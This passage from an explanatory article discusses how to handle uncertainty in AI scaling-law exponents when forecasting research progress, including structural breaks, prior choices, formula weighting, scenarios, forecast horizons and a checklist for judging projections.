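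Other forecasters have included uncertainty in the exponents. In 2023, Epoch AI published an interactive model for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model draws both exponents of the Chinchilla formula from normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.05, and it caps spending and algorithmic progress. Its 80% range for when transformative AI would arrive was 2025 to 2084, but Epoch AI warned that this was not its considered view.

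That design still has two gaps. Each draw keeps its exponents constant, so none contains a break. The model also appears to draw each exponent separately from its coefficient, which repeats the anchoring mistake. Lowering only the exponent for model size by one standard deviation raises the predicted loss penalty of a 10-billion-parameter model from 0.12 to 0.39, even though Hoffmann and colleagues measured models of about that size. A better simulation would draw complete sets of parameters that fit the data.

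### Putting a probability on a break

The most direct way to include structural uncertainty is to assign a probability to the break, as the next table does for the worked example. The exponent before 10^27 FLOP is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.064 and a standard error of 0.021. In the second and third rows, a break is equally likely to halve the exponent or reduce it to zero. The last row adds a 39% rise in the exponent as a third equally likely outcome.

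| Assumption about 10^27 FLOP | Median multiple at 10^30 | 95% interval | Chance of a multiple below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 2.1 | 1.3 to 3.4 | 9% |
| 20% chance of a downward break | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.3 | 18% |
| 50% chance of a downward break | 1.7 | 1.2 to 3.1 | 33% |
| 50% chance of a break in either direction | 1.9 | 1.2 to 3.6 | 24% |

The ends of the interval hardly move because the uncertainty about the slope is already large, but the chance of a poor outcome almost quadruples between the first row and the third. A forecaster who reports only the 95% interval would therefore leave out most of the effect of the prior on a break.

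The probability is hard to choose. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with little history, gives a rough starting point. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss held over four orders of magnitude of compute. If every order of magnitude has the same unknown chance of containing a break, and all values of that chance were equally plausible beforehand, the probability of five more without a break is (4 + 1) / (4 + 5 + 1), or 50%. This is weak evidence because it rests on one published success and concerns loss rather than research.

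A prior can also be too narrow in a direction the forecaster did not consider. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* applied this approach to compute itself. Its simulations start in 2022, when training compute was doubling about every six months, and return to a slower historical trend after about 8, 12 or 18 years, with weights of 75%, 20% and 5% respectively.

The 10,000 simulated paths gave a range of 10^25.3 to 10^26.1 FLOP for the largest training run in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok-3, released that February, used more than three times the upper limit. The prior allowed growth to slow down but hardly allowed it to speed up. A prior on the scaling exponent should allow the exponent to rise.

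The same simulations give 10^31.8 to 10^38.9 FLOP for 2050. At β = 0.08, performance would differ by a factor of 3.7 between the ends of that range, from uncertainty about compute alone. The median, 10^35.3 FLOP, is more than the best chips of the current kind could perform with a year of the world's electricity, so a forecaster should cut such a distribution off at the physical limits.

### Weighting several formulas

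Another option is to fit several curves and combine their predictions. Some curves fit the data equally well, such as a power law and a curve whose exponent starts to fall just above 10^25 FLOP. The weights for these have to come from judgement or from how well each type of curve has extrapolated elsewhere.

Formulas that allow breaks have a mixed record elsewhere. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared one such formula with four smoother ones. The formula with breaks extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while simple power laws, with or without a floor, did best on 7% and 15%. But in Bryant's tests on the largest public collection of comparable language-model runs, a formula with two breaks had an error of about 10% on the runs that used the most compute, compared with 2% for the Chinchilla formula. Bryant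 applied the breaks to a single measure that combined model size and data, which may have put that formula at a disadvantage.

How well a formula fits existing data is a poor basis for weighting it. On runs trained on simple children's stories, Bryant's own formula fitted the full dataset better than an older formula for repeated data, with an error of 0.076 against 0.085. But when both were fitted to the lower-compute runs and used to predict the highest-compute ones, Bryant's formula did worse, with an error of 0.183 against 0.079. Errors on held-out large runs are therefore a better basis for weights, though such tests usually cover less than one order of magnitude.

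A more elaborate method uses a neural network to do the weighting. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated artificial scaling curves from several formulas, with up to three breaks in random places. They trained a neural network on these curves to predict a probability distribution for the rest of a curve from its beginning. On real scaling data, its uncertainty estimates were better than those of standard Bayesian methods.

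But the training examples never include a loss curve that falls steadily throughout the observed part and breaks afterwards. Lee and colleagues left such cases out because "almost anything could happen", and including them would make the predictions too vague to be useful. That choice is sensible for planning the next model, but it leaves out the main risk to a growth projection over decades, so even this interval needs a separate allowance for future breaks.

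### Scenarios and a horizon

A forecaster who cannot defend any probabilities can report scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. The worked example then gives 2.5 if the exponent holds, 1.9 if it halves at 10^27 FLOP, and 1.45 if returns end there. These scenarios differ only in what they assume about returns above 10^27 FLOP, so readers can decide which assumption to believe. But readers may mistake the middle scenario for a forecast, and they cannot calculate an expected value or compare the risk with other risks. Scenarios are also easy to choose badly. For example, the preprint changes β together with two other parameters, so readers cannot see the effect of β alone.

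A report can also reasonably stop giving numbers beyond some horizon. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses data from 2017 to 2023 to forecast the number of large models only up to 2028. For an exponent, the natural horizon is a level of compute, because the error depends on distance from the data. The longest successful test covers four orders of magnitude, so a fit ending at 10^25 FLOP would have its horizon at 10^29 FLOP. The central path passes that level soon after 2030. Refitting the exponent to newer models would extend the horizon.

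The objection to stopping the projection at a horizon is that governments must make some decisions about pensions, power stations and debt that last for decades, and they will use somebody else's number if a careful forecaster offers none. Forecasters can meet part of that need with conditional statements, such as "If β stays at 0.08 and compute grows 1.5-fold a year, efficiency rises by 3.3% a year." This is true at any date, and forecasters can say it without claiming that the conditions will hold.

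The best report probably combines these methods. A forecaster can reasonably give probabilities up to about 10^29 FLOP, because researchers have at least tested similarly long extrapolations of loss. Beyond that, up to the middle of the century, it is more honest to give scenarios with different exponents than a single interval. Forecasters should not publish a growth figure for 300 years ahead that depends on today's exponent, because nobody has evidence for one.

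Any format should state the conditions next to the result. For example, the last row of the break table shows research efficiency rising 1.9-fold between 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.6, if there is a 50% chance of a break at 10^27 and research rises in proportion to test scores. The second condition matters more than the first. Without any break, the central multiple is 2.1, but it ranges from 1.2 to 9 as κ, the power that links scores to research, varies from 0.3 to 3.

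### Questions for judging a projection

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| What does the exponent measure, and how does it turn into research? | The model treats a 5% higher test score as 5% more research without an argument, or predicts scores above 100%. |
| Which range of compute do the data cover? | The text gives no upper limit, or one that contradicts the data table. |
| How far beyond that range does the projection go? | The forecaster states the distance only in years, never in orders of magnitude. |
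| Does the range for the exponent reflect the estimate? | The scenarios use a narrower range than the regression's own interval, with no explanation. |
| What stays fixed when the exponent varies? | A higher exponent makes today's AI less capable. |
| Can the exponent change along the way? | Every scenario keeps it constant from start to finish. |
| Which parameters does the simulation draw, and where do their errors come from? | The exponent is not among them, or the errors rest on an assumed percentage. |
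| Is the compute path realistic? | Compute suddenly grows at a fraction of its recent rate, or a training run needs more electricity than the world generates. |
| Has the formula predicted larger models than those used to fit it? | The only evidence is a high R-squared or a narrow interval within the data. |
| Where do the numbers stop? | The forecaster gives growth 300 years ahead as confidently as growth in 2050. |
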